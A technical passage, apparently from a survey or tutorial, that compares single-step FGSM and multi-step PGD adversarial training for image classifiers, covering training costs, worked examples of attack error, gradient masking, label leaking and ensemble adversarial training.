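Training time fell by a factor of nearly 800, from 4,966 minutes to 6.3, but the single step accounts for only a factor of 2.8. PGD-7 training became 284 times faster with no change to the number of attack steps. It ran for about a twentieth as many epochs, because of the learning-rate schedule and because training lasted only long enough to reach 45%. Each epoch took about a fourteenth of the time because of mixed precision, a smaller network and different code. The published CIFAR-10 times do not show how much each of these three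 contributed.

Switching from PGD-7 to FGSM made each epoch 4.1 times faster, close to the factor of 4 expected from counting passes. But FGSM needed 15 epochs instead of 10, so the overall speedup was 2.8 times.

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues took 12.1 hours to train with FGSM and 52.2 hours with Free training, both on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs. At ε = 2/255, robust accuracy was almost equal, though FGSM's clean accuracy was about 3.5 points lower. FGSM's shorter training time cannot be due to fewer attack steps, because it uses two passes per batch and Free training uses one.

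Most of the 40 hours saved came from FGSM's shorter schedule. FGSM ran for 15 epochs, or 30 passes, while Free training ran for 92 passes. At Free training's 34 minutes per pass, 30 passes would take 17 hours. FGSM took 14.6 hours in ordinary precision, partly because it began with larger batches of smaller images. Mixed precision saved the last 2.5 hours, and would also have shortened Free training to 38.8 hours.

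Free training benefited less from a short schedule. With the fast techniques and 30 passes at ε = 4/255, its robust accuracy was about 28%, compared with 31% on its full schedule and 30% for FGSM. Wong and colleagues caution that they had not tuned the techniques for Free training, so it might do better with tuning.

### Costs that pass counts leave out

Some single-step methods start each attack from the perturbation that the same image had in an earlier epoch. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) also reuses perturbations across epochs, but to speed up multi-step training. Reusing perturbations requires storing one for each training image. At four bytes per value, this takes about 0.6 GB for CIFAR-10, 4.9 GB for Tiny-ImageNet and 770 GB for ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels.

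Pan and Yao measured peak GPU memory on Tiny-ImageNet. Plain FGSM training used 4.6 GB, while FGSM-PGI, which starts from stored perturbations, used 18.6 GB. The extra 14 GB is much larger than one set of perturbations, so the program must be holding other data too. FGSM-UAP avoids most of this increase by sharing a few perturbations among all the images. It used 4.6 GB but took about a third longer to train than plain FGSM.

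Many single-step methods add a regulariser to the loss, a penalty that keeps the loss smooth around each image. Computing it can require further passes through the network. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the usual loss with an upper bound that also depends on the network's scores for the clean image. This change lengthened one form of FGSM training from 0.86 to 1.16 hours.

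GradAlign, which penalises differences between the input gradients at nearby points, adds much more computation because it has to compute a second gradient and then differentiate through the gradients. Although it uses a single-step attack, it can take longer than multi-step training. In You and Lee's tests on CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 3.02 hours and PGD-10 training took 2.34 hours. In Pan and Yao's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds and PGD training took 28,575.

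*Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks* (Chang, He and Li, 2018) uses two gradients to find two adversarial examples per image. Its loss includes the clean image and both adversarial examples, so a straightforward program needs five passes per batch. The iterative method it is compared against uses 30 gradients for its attack and trains on clean and adversarial images, so it needs 32 passes. The overall saving is therefore about 6.4-fold, compared with 15-fold for the attack gradients alone. The paper gives no training times to check this estimate against.

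A network trained with single-step attacks can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks while its accuracy under FGSM stays high, so developers need to check it against a stronger attack during training. Wong and colleagues ran PGD-5 on one batch at the end of each epoch. With batches of 128 CIFAR-10 images, this adds less than 1% to the passes in FGSM training. Pan and Yao used a more thorough check, PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images, to choose which version of each network to keep. Running it after every epoch would add about 11% to FGSM training but only 3% to PGD-7 training.

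A check at the end of an epoch may come too late. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) observe in *SORA* that the collapse often happens within a single epoch and that most single-step methods cannot recover from it. The developer then has to go back to a saved version of the network. Their warning measure compares the input gradient from the attack with the one from the weight update. As in Free training, the second gradient comes from a backward pass that training already requires, so the measure adds no passes. In one FGSM run, the measure began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

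Teymourian and colleagues also point out that several methods need new settings for each data set and network to avoid the collapse. Counted in passes, four FGSM runs take as much computation as one PGD-7 run, so trying four settings eliminates the saving if PGD-7 works the first time.

Testing adds computation to every trial. Wong and colleagues tested with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts, which can require 5 million single-image passes on 10,000 test images. By comparison, 15 epochs of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 require 1.5 million.

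### Why training times from different papers are hard to compare

The time for an epoch of PGD-k training is roughly a + kb, where a is the time for an ordinary epoch and b is the time that each attack step adds. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) models its measured times this way. Compared with FGSM, the slowdown is

$$\frac{a+kb}{a+b}$$

If b equals a, this is (k + 1)/2, the ratio from pass counting. A smaller b gives a smaller slowdown. The 2026 paper's figures imply that a is about 5.5 seconds and b about 2.6, so PGD-7 would take about 2.9 times as long as FGSM rather than 4 times.

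Other published times give very different values of b. For example, *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports 19.25 seconds for an ordinary epoch and 123.85 seconds for one with a 20-step attack.

| Source | GPU | Attack steps | Measured time, relative to ordinary training | Predicted by pass count | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | RTX 2080 Ti | 7 | 8.0 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | – | 7 | 6.9 | 8 | 0.85 |
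| You and Lee | RTX 4090 | 10 | 4.1 | 11 | 0.31 |
| *Ignition Phase* | RTX 4090D | 20 | 6.4 | 21 | 0.27 |

Wong and colleagues did not time ordinary training, so their row uses Free training, which makes the same number of passes. With b/a at 0.3, PGD-10 takes about 3.1 times as long as FGSM rather than 5.5. The two lowest values come from the newest GPUs. Loading and preparing images may take a larger share of the time on a fast GPU, but the networks and code also differ, and four results are too few to identify the cause.

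*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) found a similar gap with language models. On one model, its method reduced the measured time by 31.8%, close to the estimated 31.5% reduction in arithmetic. On another, the measured time fell by only 12.7%, less than the estimate. The paper attributes the gap to fixed overhead, such as starting operations on the GPU and moving data in memory.

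Relative training times can differ even under similar settings. Pan and Yao trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with batches of 128, as did You and Lee. GradAlign took 5.2 times as long as N-FGSM, a variant of FGSM with a noisier start, in You and Lee's study and 2.9 times as long in Pan and Yao's. In You and Lee's study, N-FGSM took 0.58 hours and FGSM with a random start took 0.86 hours, though both need two passes per batch.

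The measured saving also depends on when training stops. When Wong and colleagues ran PGD-7 for 40 epochs and FGSM for 30, PGD-7 took 5.7 times as long, compared with 2.8 times when both stopped at 45% robust accuracy. The longer PGD-7 run also produced a network about 4.6 points more robust than FGSM's. Pan and Yao avoid many of these problems by using the same settings for each method, and in their tests PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as FGSM on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. But their fixed schedule of 100 epochs doesn't count the time a method could have saved by stopping earlier.

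## Why is a single step an imprecise attack?

FGSM finds the best perturbation for a linear approximation of the loss. On real networks, the loss is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, so the approximation is inexact. A single step can therefore fall well short of the inner maximum, and sometimes it even lowers the loss.

### How large the error is

The next term of the Taylor expansion shows what FGSM leaves out:

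$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{T} H\,\delta$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its entry H_ij is the rate at which the gradient at pixel i changes as pixel j changes. For the FGSM perturbation δ = εs, where s = sign(g), this becomes

$$L(x+\varepsilon s) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\|g\|_1 + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\, s^{T} H s$$

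The predicted gain, ε‖g‖₁, grows in proportion to ε, but the error grows with ε² and with the curvature sᵀHs. If sᵀHs is negative, the loss rises by less than the predicted gain, and once ε exceeds 2‖g‖₁/|sᵀHs|, the loss is lower than on the clean input.

Most entries of H describe interactions between pairs of pixels, and a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.7 million pairs. FGSM chooses each pixel's direction as if all the other pixels were fixed, so it ignores all of these interactions.

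Some curvature in the loss does not weaken the attack. If the class scores were linear in the pixels, the cross-entropy loss would be convex, and a convex loss always rises by at least as much as its linear approximation predicts. This is why FGSM raised the loss by more than predicted on logistic regression. The increase can fall short of the prediction only if the scores are nonlinear. In a ReLU network, their slope changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off.

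Second derivatives miss these abrupt bends. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, instead measure the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the budget:

$$\gamma = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g\cdot\delta\,\big|$$

The inner maximum is at most L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ + γ, and the loss FGSM reaches is at least L(x) + ε‖g‖₁ − γ. FGSM therefore falls at most 2γ short of the maximum.

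### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an input with two values, a budget of ε = 1, and a loss that starts at 0 and changes with the perturbation as

$$L(\delta_1,\delta_2) = \delta_1 + 0.1\,\delta_2 - 2\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

The gradient at the starting point is (1, 0.1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the linear approximation gives a loss of 1.1. The actual loss there is 1 + 0.1 − 2 = −0.9, lower than if the attacker had done nothing.

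A multi-step attack with signed steps of 0.25 starts from the same point and recomputes the gradient (1 − 2δ₂, 0.1 − 2δ₁) before each step:

| Step | Gradient before the step | New point | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.150 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.4) | (0.50, 0.00) | 0.500 |
| 3 | (1.0, −0.9) | (0.75, −0.25) | 1.100 |
| 4 | (1.5, −1.4) | (1.00, −0.50) | 1.950 |
| 5 | (2.0, −1.9) | (1.00, −0.75) | 2.425 |
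| 6 | (2.5, −1.9) | (1.00, −1.00) | 2.900 |

This is the true inner maximum. The loss is linear in each coordinate, so its highest value must lie at a corner of the square, and the other three corners give −0.9, 1.1 and −3.1. The linear approximation is off by at most γ = 2, so FGSM could miss the maximum by up to 4, and here it misses by 3.8.

### Where the single step goes wrong

FGSM computes the gradient only at the starting point, where raising δ₂ raises the loss slightly, so it raises δ₂. But the derivative with respect to δ₂ is 0.1 − 2δ₁, which turns negative once δ₁ passes 0.05 and is −1.9 when δ₁ is 1. The multi-step attack makes the same mistake in its first step, but then recomputes the gradient and lowers δ₂.

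Taking the sign also discards the relative sizes of the derivatives. The derivative for δ₁ is ten times the one for δ₂, yet FGSM moves both coordinates equally far. A step in proportion to the gradient would go to (1, 0.1), where the loss is 0.81. The linear approximation predicts that moving δ₂ the rest of the way to 1 will raise the loss by another 0.09, but it lowers the loss by 1.71. Ignoring the sizes does no harm when the loss is exactly linear, but when it is curved, small derivatives change sign most easily.

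The step can also be too long. Along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the loss at the point (t, t) is 1.1t − 2t². It peaks at 0.151 when t is 0.275 and is negative beyond 0.55. FGSM goes straight to (1, 1) and tries no points in between, which is the limitation You and Lee point to when they describe its fixed step of ε. For a quadratic loss, Teymourian and colleagues derive the best length of a signed step, which is ‖g‖₁/|sᵀHs| when sᵀHs is negative. In the example, this is 1.1/4 = 0.275. The point (1, 1) is an abnormal adversarial example, the term researchers use for an attacked input with a lower loss than the clean input.

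Recomputing the gradient raises the loss far more here than stopping earlier does. The best point on the diagonal gives a loss of 0.151, while the multi-step attack, which also takes the sign of the gradient, reaches 2.9.

### Measured gaps between FGSM and PGD

Attacking the same fixed network with FGSM and PGD shows how much the imprecision matters. Mądry and colleagues did this for a small and a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, training each once on clean images and once against PGD. The last column below divides the accuracy lost under FGSM by the accuracy lost under PGD.

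| Network | Training | Clean | Under FGSM | Under PGD | Gap in points | FGSM's share of the PGD drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 26.7 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 29.2 | 68% |
| CIFAR-10, small | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 8.0 | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 10.3 | 75% |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.8% | 95.6% | 89.3% | 6.3 | 34% |

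On CIFAR-10, FGSM fails to fool the undefended networks on about three images in ten, while PGD fools them on nearly all of those images. PGD training narrows the gap between accuracy under FGSM and accuracy under PGD to between 8 and 10 points. Much of this narrowing occurs because attacks can fool the trained networks on fewer images, since the accuracy drop from FGSM rises only from about 70% to about 76% of the drop from PGD.

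The 6.3-point gap in the MNIST row is misleadingly small, because FGSM finds just a third of the errors that the strongest PGD attack finds. It finds 57% as many errors as a single run of 40 steps, which leaves 93.2% accuracy. For an undefended MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM lowers accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, so the gap between FGSM and any stronger attack can be at most 6.4 points.

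Accuracy can make a weak attack look stronger than it is, because it doesn't measure how much further the loss could rise once an image is misclassified. Adversarial training uses the loss, and by that measure the shortfall looks worse. Tramèr and colleagues compared Step-LL, the single step towards the least likely class, with an iterative attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. On an ordinary Inception v3, a widely used image classifier, Step-LL reached about 19% of the best loss on average. This interprets their phrase "within 19% of the optimum loss" as a share of the best loss rather than a gap of 19%, because they treat lower values as signs of a weaker attack.

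The two attacks' perturbations also pointed in very different directions. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. If both attacks had changed every pixel value by exactly ε, the signs of their changes would have matched for only about 57% of the values. Mądry and colleagues also found adversarial perturbations whose inner product with the clean gradient was negative, which means the linear approximation predicts that they will lower the loss.

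An attack that computes a second gradient causes many of the errors that a single-step attack misses. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on three undefended ImageNet networks at ε = 16/256. They also tested an attack that takes a random step of ε/2, then a single gradient step of ε/2. The table gives error rates on the attacked images.

| Attack | Gradients | Inception v4 | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
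|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | 1 | 60.2% | 69.6% | 50.7% |
| Random step, then Step-LL | 1 | 70.5% | 80.0% | 56.3% |
| Two steps of Step-LL | 2 | 78.5% | 86.3% | 69.9% |

The attack with the random step uses half its perturbation budget on noise, and the random and gradient steps cancel for about half the pixels. Surprisingly, it still fools the networks more often than a single full gradient step. Tramèr and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss is generally less smooth right next to the data, so a gradient from slightly further away is a better guide. Avoiding the full step on every pixel may also help, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

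The worked example behaves the same way. A random step of 0.5 in each coordinate leads to one of four points, and a signed step of 0.5 from there gives a loss of 0.5, 2.9, 0.6 or 0. The average loss is 1.0, compared with −0.9 for FGSM.

### How the gap changes with the budget

In the example, FGSM comes much closer to the best possible attack when the budget ε is smaller. FGSM reaches a loss of 1.1ε − 2ε², while the highest loss within the budget is 0.9ε + 2ε² when ε is at least 0.05.

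| ε | Loss FGSM predicts | Loss FGSM reaches | Best loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 0.090 | 0.110 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 0.50 | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.950 |
| 1.00 | 1.100 | −0.900 | 2.900 |

ImageNet networks show a similar pattern. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 with Step-LL and with its iterated form, which repeats small steps as BIM does. The network classified about 78% of clean images correctly.

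| ε (0–255 scale) | Accuracy under Step-LL | Accuracy under iterated Step-LL | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30.8% | 23.3% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 27.2% | 5.5% | 21.7 |
| 8 | 27.2% | 1.8% | 25.4 |
| 16 | 29.5% | 0.7% | 28.8 |

Step-LL gets slightly weaker as ε rises from 8 to 16. The best possible attack cannot get weaker, because every perturbation allowed at 8 is still allowed at 16, so the larger step must be overshooting on some images. Curvature does not explain all of the widening gap between Step-LL and the iterated attack, because the iterated attack also went from two or three steps to 20 as the budget grew.

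More steps helped much less when the attack did not target a chosen class. Under BIM, which raises the loss of the true class, accuracy was 31.4% at ε = 2 and still 25.9% at ε = 16. The measured gap between single-step and multi-step attacks therefore depends on the multi-step attack's objective as well as its number of steps.

The comparison stops being useful at very large budgets. In an earlier ImageNet test, Kurakin and colleagues found that accuracy under FGSM fell slowly beyond ε = 32 and was almost zero by ε = 128, but by then the noise had made the images unrecognisable even to people. BIM produced better adversarial images than FGSM only below ε = 48.

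### When one step is nearly exact

FGSM finds the inner maximum when the loss is linear. It also does so on a curved loss if no entry of the gradient changes sign within the budget, because raising a given pixel then either always increases the loss or always decreases it, whatever the values of the other pixels. Logistic regression meets this condition for any ε. The two-dimensional example meets it only up to ε = 0.05, where the derivative for δ₂ reaches zero.

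A deep network's loss is rarely exactly linear in the input, but it is closer to linear when the perturbation budget ε is small. Mądry and colleagues observe that for smaller ε the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to find adversarial examples close to those PGD finds, which makes FGSM a reasonable attack to train against. The correlation between adversarial directions and the gradient at the clean input weakened as the perturbations grew.

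A network can also have a nearly linear loss at the usual budget. At ε = 8/255, Qin and colleagues estimated γ to be around 0.1 for CIFAR-10 networks trained with four or more PGD steps. By the 2γ bound, FGSM would then miss the inner maximum by a few tenths at most. A miss of that size still matters for images close to a decision boundary, so it is compatible with the 8 to 10 point gap on PGD-trained networks. The estimates come from a 50-step search for the largest error, so the true values could be higher.

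The loss may not stay this linear as the weights change. Teymourian and colleagues show that an FGSM-trained network had similar accuracy under FGSM and PGD early in training, when its loss was roughly linear, but that the two accuracies diverged as the loss became less linear.

Qin and colleagues also tried to make the loss more linear by adding a penalty on γ to the training objective. When they moved from a weaker to a stronger attack on CIFAR-10, the penalised network's accuracy fell by 2.2 points, compared with 5.6 for a PGD-trained network. Both attacks used many steps, so this is only indirect evidence about FGSM, but it fits the idea that a weak attack is almost as effective as a strong one when the loss is nearly linear.

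## Why does a network trained on FGSM often resist only FGSM?

The gap between the loss FGSM reaches and the inner maximum depends on the network's weights, which change during training. Training on FGSM examples can therefore lower the training loss in two ways. It can make the network robust, or it can reshape the loss around each image so that FGSM steps in a harmless direction while other perturbations within the budget still fool the network.

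### Two solutions to the same training problem

Tramèr and colleagues set out this argument by writing down what single-step training minimises. In place of the inner maximum, it uses the loss at the point FGSM picks:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta),\,y)\big],\qquad \delta_{\text{FGSM}}(\theta)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

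The perturbation depends on θ. If the network is flexible enough, two different kinds of weights bring this objective close to zero. Robust weights give a low loss everywhere within the budget. The other kind, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, gives a low loss at the FGSM point but a high loss elsewhere. The original min-max problem rules out the degenerate solution because it minimizes the highest loss within the budget.

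A network at a degenerate minimum shows gradient masking, which means that its gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist. The change in the loss can be very small. Take a single input value, a budget of ε = 1 and the loss

$$L(\delta) = 1-\delta+2\delta\,e^{-400\delta^2}$$

Without the last term, the loss is a straight line, so FGSM moves to δ = −1 and finds the maximum of 2. The last term is negligible except very close to δ = 0, where it changes the slope from −1 to +1. FGSM now moves to δ = +1, where the loss is 0. The loss at δ = −1 is still 2, so the input is as vulnerable as before.

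The argument shows that degenerate minima exist, but not that training reaches them. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) found that FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 was unstable. The same recipe produced one network almost as robust as a PGD-trained network and another with no robustness.

| Training attack | Clean | FGSM, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
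| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255, robust run | 67.0% | 33.5% | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 8/255, masked run | 78.0% | 73.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, ε = 16/255 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-LL, ε = 8/255 | 74.0% | 31.5% | 23.5% | 21.0% |
| Step-LL, ε = 16/255 | 70.5% | 57.0% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The figures are all multiples of half a point, which suggests that only about 200 images were tested, but the differences between the robust and masked networks are far too large to be explained by the small sample. Someone who tested only with FGSM would rank the two least robust networks first.

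### Step-LL training on ImageNet

The failure first appeared at scale in 2016, when Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on Step-LL examples. They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, because training with a fixed ε made the network robust only to that value. The table compares the accuracy of the adversarially trained network with that of an ordinary one. Both classify about 78% of clean images correctly.

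| Attack | Training | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | Ordinary | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Step-LL | Step-LL | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated Step-LL | Ordinary | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterated Step-LL | Step-LL | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| BIM | Ordinary | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| BIM | Step-LL | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

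At ε = 16, training raised accuracy by 44 points under Step-LL but by less than one point under the iterated attack. Under BIM, the trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one.

Doubling the network's width brought accuracy on single-step images close to clean accuracy, but no network came close under multi-step attacks. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, without success, and suggested that robustness to them might need much larger networks. But Shafahi and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 with PGD-2 and reached useful robustness at ε = 4/255, so size was probably not the main obstacle.

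Kurakin and colleagues found that adversarial training gave some protection against black-box attackers, who often build adversarial examples on their own network and hope that these transfer to the target. At ε = 16, 47% to 59% of the FGSM examples that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 9% to 15% for iterated Step-LL. Tramèr and colleagues later found that the trained network resists only single-step examples computed from its own gradients, so a black-box attacker can still fool it with single-step examples that transfer from another network.

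### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained with FGSM instead of Step-LL, the network became more accurate on FGSM images (86.2% at ε = 2 and 88.7% at ε = 8) than on clean ones (76.6%). They call this label leaking. By their definition, a label has leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding adversarial image made without it.

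The leak is possible because FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation. In a two-class linear classifier with weights w, the FGSM perturbation is −ε sign(w) for every image of class +1 and +ε sign(w) for every image of class −1, so the pattern alone reveals the label. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, because the perturbation always lowers the score of the true class, but a deep network can learn to recognise it. A deep network's gradients vary from image to image, which makes the pattern less uniform, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that a single step is still simple and predictable enough to recognise. The pattern helps most on images that the network would otherwise misclassify, so accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy on clean images.

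Step-LL avoids this because it takes its target class from the network's output on the clean image. The perturbation therefore adds no information about the label beyond what the image gave. A network trained and tested with Step-LL had 77.3% accuracy on clean images and at most 73.4% on attacked images. Label leaking also disappeared with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied.

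Another way to avoid using the true label is to run FGSM with the class the network predicts. This works for testing, but training with it on ImageNet barely helped. After 90,000 training steps, accuracy under FGSM at ε = 4 was 42.0%, compared with 39.0% without adversarial training and 75.1% after Step-LL training.

Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the MNIST classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues. At ε = 0.3, it affected 79 of the 10,000 test images, too few to outweigh the errors the attack caused, so nobody had noticed it.

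Gradients can become misleading even when the attack does not use the true label. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that networks trained on least-likely-class attacks were also more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, and that starting the training attack from a random point prevented this. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports the same effect without true labels and offers a different explanation, which does not require the perturbation to reveal the label. After single-step training, the gradients at the clean and perturbed images were slightly negatively correlated over a range of small ε. A step along the clean gradient can then lower the loss, as in the one-dimensional example, where FGSM reduces it from 1 to 0.

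Tramèr and colleagues showed on MNIST that gradient masking can occur without label leaking. They used the predicted class, not the true label, to compute the FGSM examples for training. Before this training, FGSM reached 17% and 25% of the best known loss on two convolutional networks, and afterward it reached about 0% on both. On a fully connected network, whose loss stayed closer to linear, the figure fell from 49% to 16%.

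### Sharp curvature next to the image

On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues examined the adversarially trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues and their own Inception ResNet v2, trained the same way. Step-LL reached 19% of the best known loss on Inception v3 without adversarial training and 7% with it. On Inception ResNet v2, the share fell from 17% to 8%. The average cosine similarity between single-step and multi-step perturbations on Inception v3 fell from 0.13 to 0.02, so their directions became almost unrelated.

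The average gradient was longer after training, at 0.17 compared with 0.10, so a flat loss with tiny gradients is unlikely to be what weakened the attack. Plots of the loss around individual images show sharp bends very close to the image, and the gradient at the image is a poor guide to the loss beyond them. Gomes found the same shape on CIFAR-10, where the loss of a masked network rises steeply along the gradient near the image and then quickly falls, while the loss of a robust network rises much less.

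The curvature develops during training, which fits the growing gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy that Teymourian and colleagues observed. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) found the same divergence in the loss of a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM, but not in one trained with PGD. The gap can also widen abruptly, which is called catastrophic overfitting.

### Transferred attacks and R+FGSM

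If masking is the reason for the apparent robustness, attacks that avoid the gradient at the clean image should do better. Tramèr and colleagues tested two such attacks. The first transfers Step-LL perturbations from another network, so the target's gradients play no part. The second is the attack with a random step that also beat Step-LL on undefended networks. Its FGSM version is called R+FGSM:

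$$x' = x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(z),\quad z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x'+(\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta,x',y)\big)$$

The random step moves the image out of the sharply curved region before the attack computes its single gradient. On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues used the Step-LL version, R+Step-LL, with α = ε/2 and ε = 16/256. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

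| Network attacked | Clean | Step-LL | Step-LL from Inception v4 | R+Step-LL | Two steps of Step-LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3, Step-LL training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception ResNet v2, Step-LL training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

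Attacks computed from a network's own gradients are much stronger than transferred ones on the ordinary networks, but weaker on the adversarially trained networks. Step-LL adds less than 5 percentage points to the trained Inception v3's clean error when computed on that network, and 14 when computed on an unrelated, undefended one. The same transferred attack caused 43.8% errors on the ordinary Inception v3 and 36.3% on the trained one, so training did give some protection, but much less than the white-box results imply.

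Perturbations computed on the trained Inception v3 were also weaker against other networks. They caused 31.1% errors on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the ordinary Inception v3. Training had therefore made the attack produce worse perturbations. If the network had only learned to resist strong perturbations of one kind, those perturbations should still have fooled Inception v4, which was not trained on them.

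R+Step-LL raised the error of the trained Inception v3 from 26.6% to 64.8%, more than two gradient steps did. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the gradient at the image is worse than a random direction for finding adversarial examples. In the one-dimensional example, a two-step attack with steps of 0.5 first moves to +0.5 and then back to 0, where the loss is 1. If the first step is random, it leads to −0.5 or +0.5. The gradient has the correct sign at both points, so following it for the second step gives a loss of 2 or 1, or 1.5 on average. The finding does not hold for every network, because two gradient steps were still stronger than R+Step-LL on the trained Inception ResNet v2.

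Training on R+FGSM did not solve the problem. A convolutional network trained this way on MNIST for 100 epochs reached over 90% accuracy under R+FGSM but only 18.0% under PGD-20. Wong and colleagues later got a different form of random start to work on CIFAR-10.

### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum exists because changing the network's weights also changes the attack. As a remedy, Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training, which takes some of the perturbations from other networks that are already trained and stay fixed. Changing the new network's weights cannot weaken these perturbations, so training can lower the loss on the perturbed examples only by getting the network to classify them correctly.

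For each batch, the program chooses at random between the network in training and one of the fixed networks, computes Step-LL perturbations on it, and replaces half of the batch with attacked images. Developers can compute the perturbations from the fixed networks in advance, so with n − 1 fixed networks, only one batch in n needs an attack pass during training. But Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge, compared with 187 for plain Step-LL training.

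Tramèr and colleagues tested the results with 20 black-box attacks transferred from networks they had not used in training. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of these attacks.

| Network | Training | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Worst black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | Step-LL | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
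| Inception v3 | Ensemble, 2 fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | Ensemble, 3 fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Step-LL | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Ensemble, 2 fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

On both architectures, the worst black-box error was about 7 points lower than with Step-LL training, while clean error was 0.4 to 2.2 points higher. Adding a third fixed network reduced the black-box error by only another 0.6 points, so most of the gain came from computing perturbations on networks other than the one being trained, rather than from the variety of those networks. White-box Step-LL attacks succeeded more often because fewer of the training perturbations came from the network itself.

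Masking also decreased. Step-LL reached 13% and 18% of the best loss on the two Inception v3 ensembles, up from 7%, and taking two gradient steps was again a stronger attack than R+Step-LL. The networks were still vulnerable to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report, without giving figures, that error rates under iterated Step-LL and R+Step-LL were similar to those of the Step-LL-trained Inception v3. That network had an error rate of 64.8% under R+Step-LL, and Kurakin and colleagues measured 98.5% under the iterated attack at ε = 16.

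*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning* also trains on perturbations from another network, but computes them with a multi-step attack. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reduced the trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 15% at ε = 0.015, about half the usual perturbation budget.

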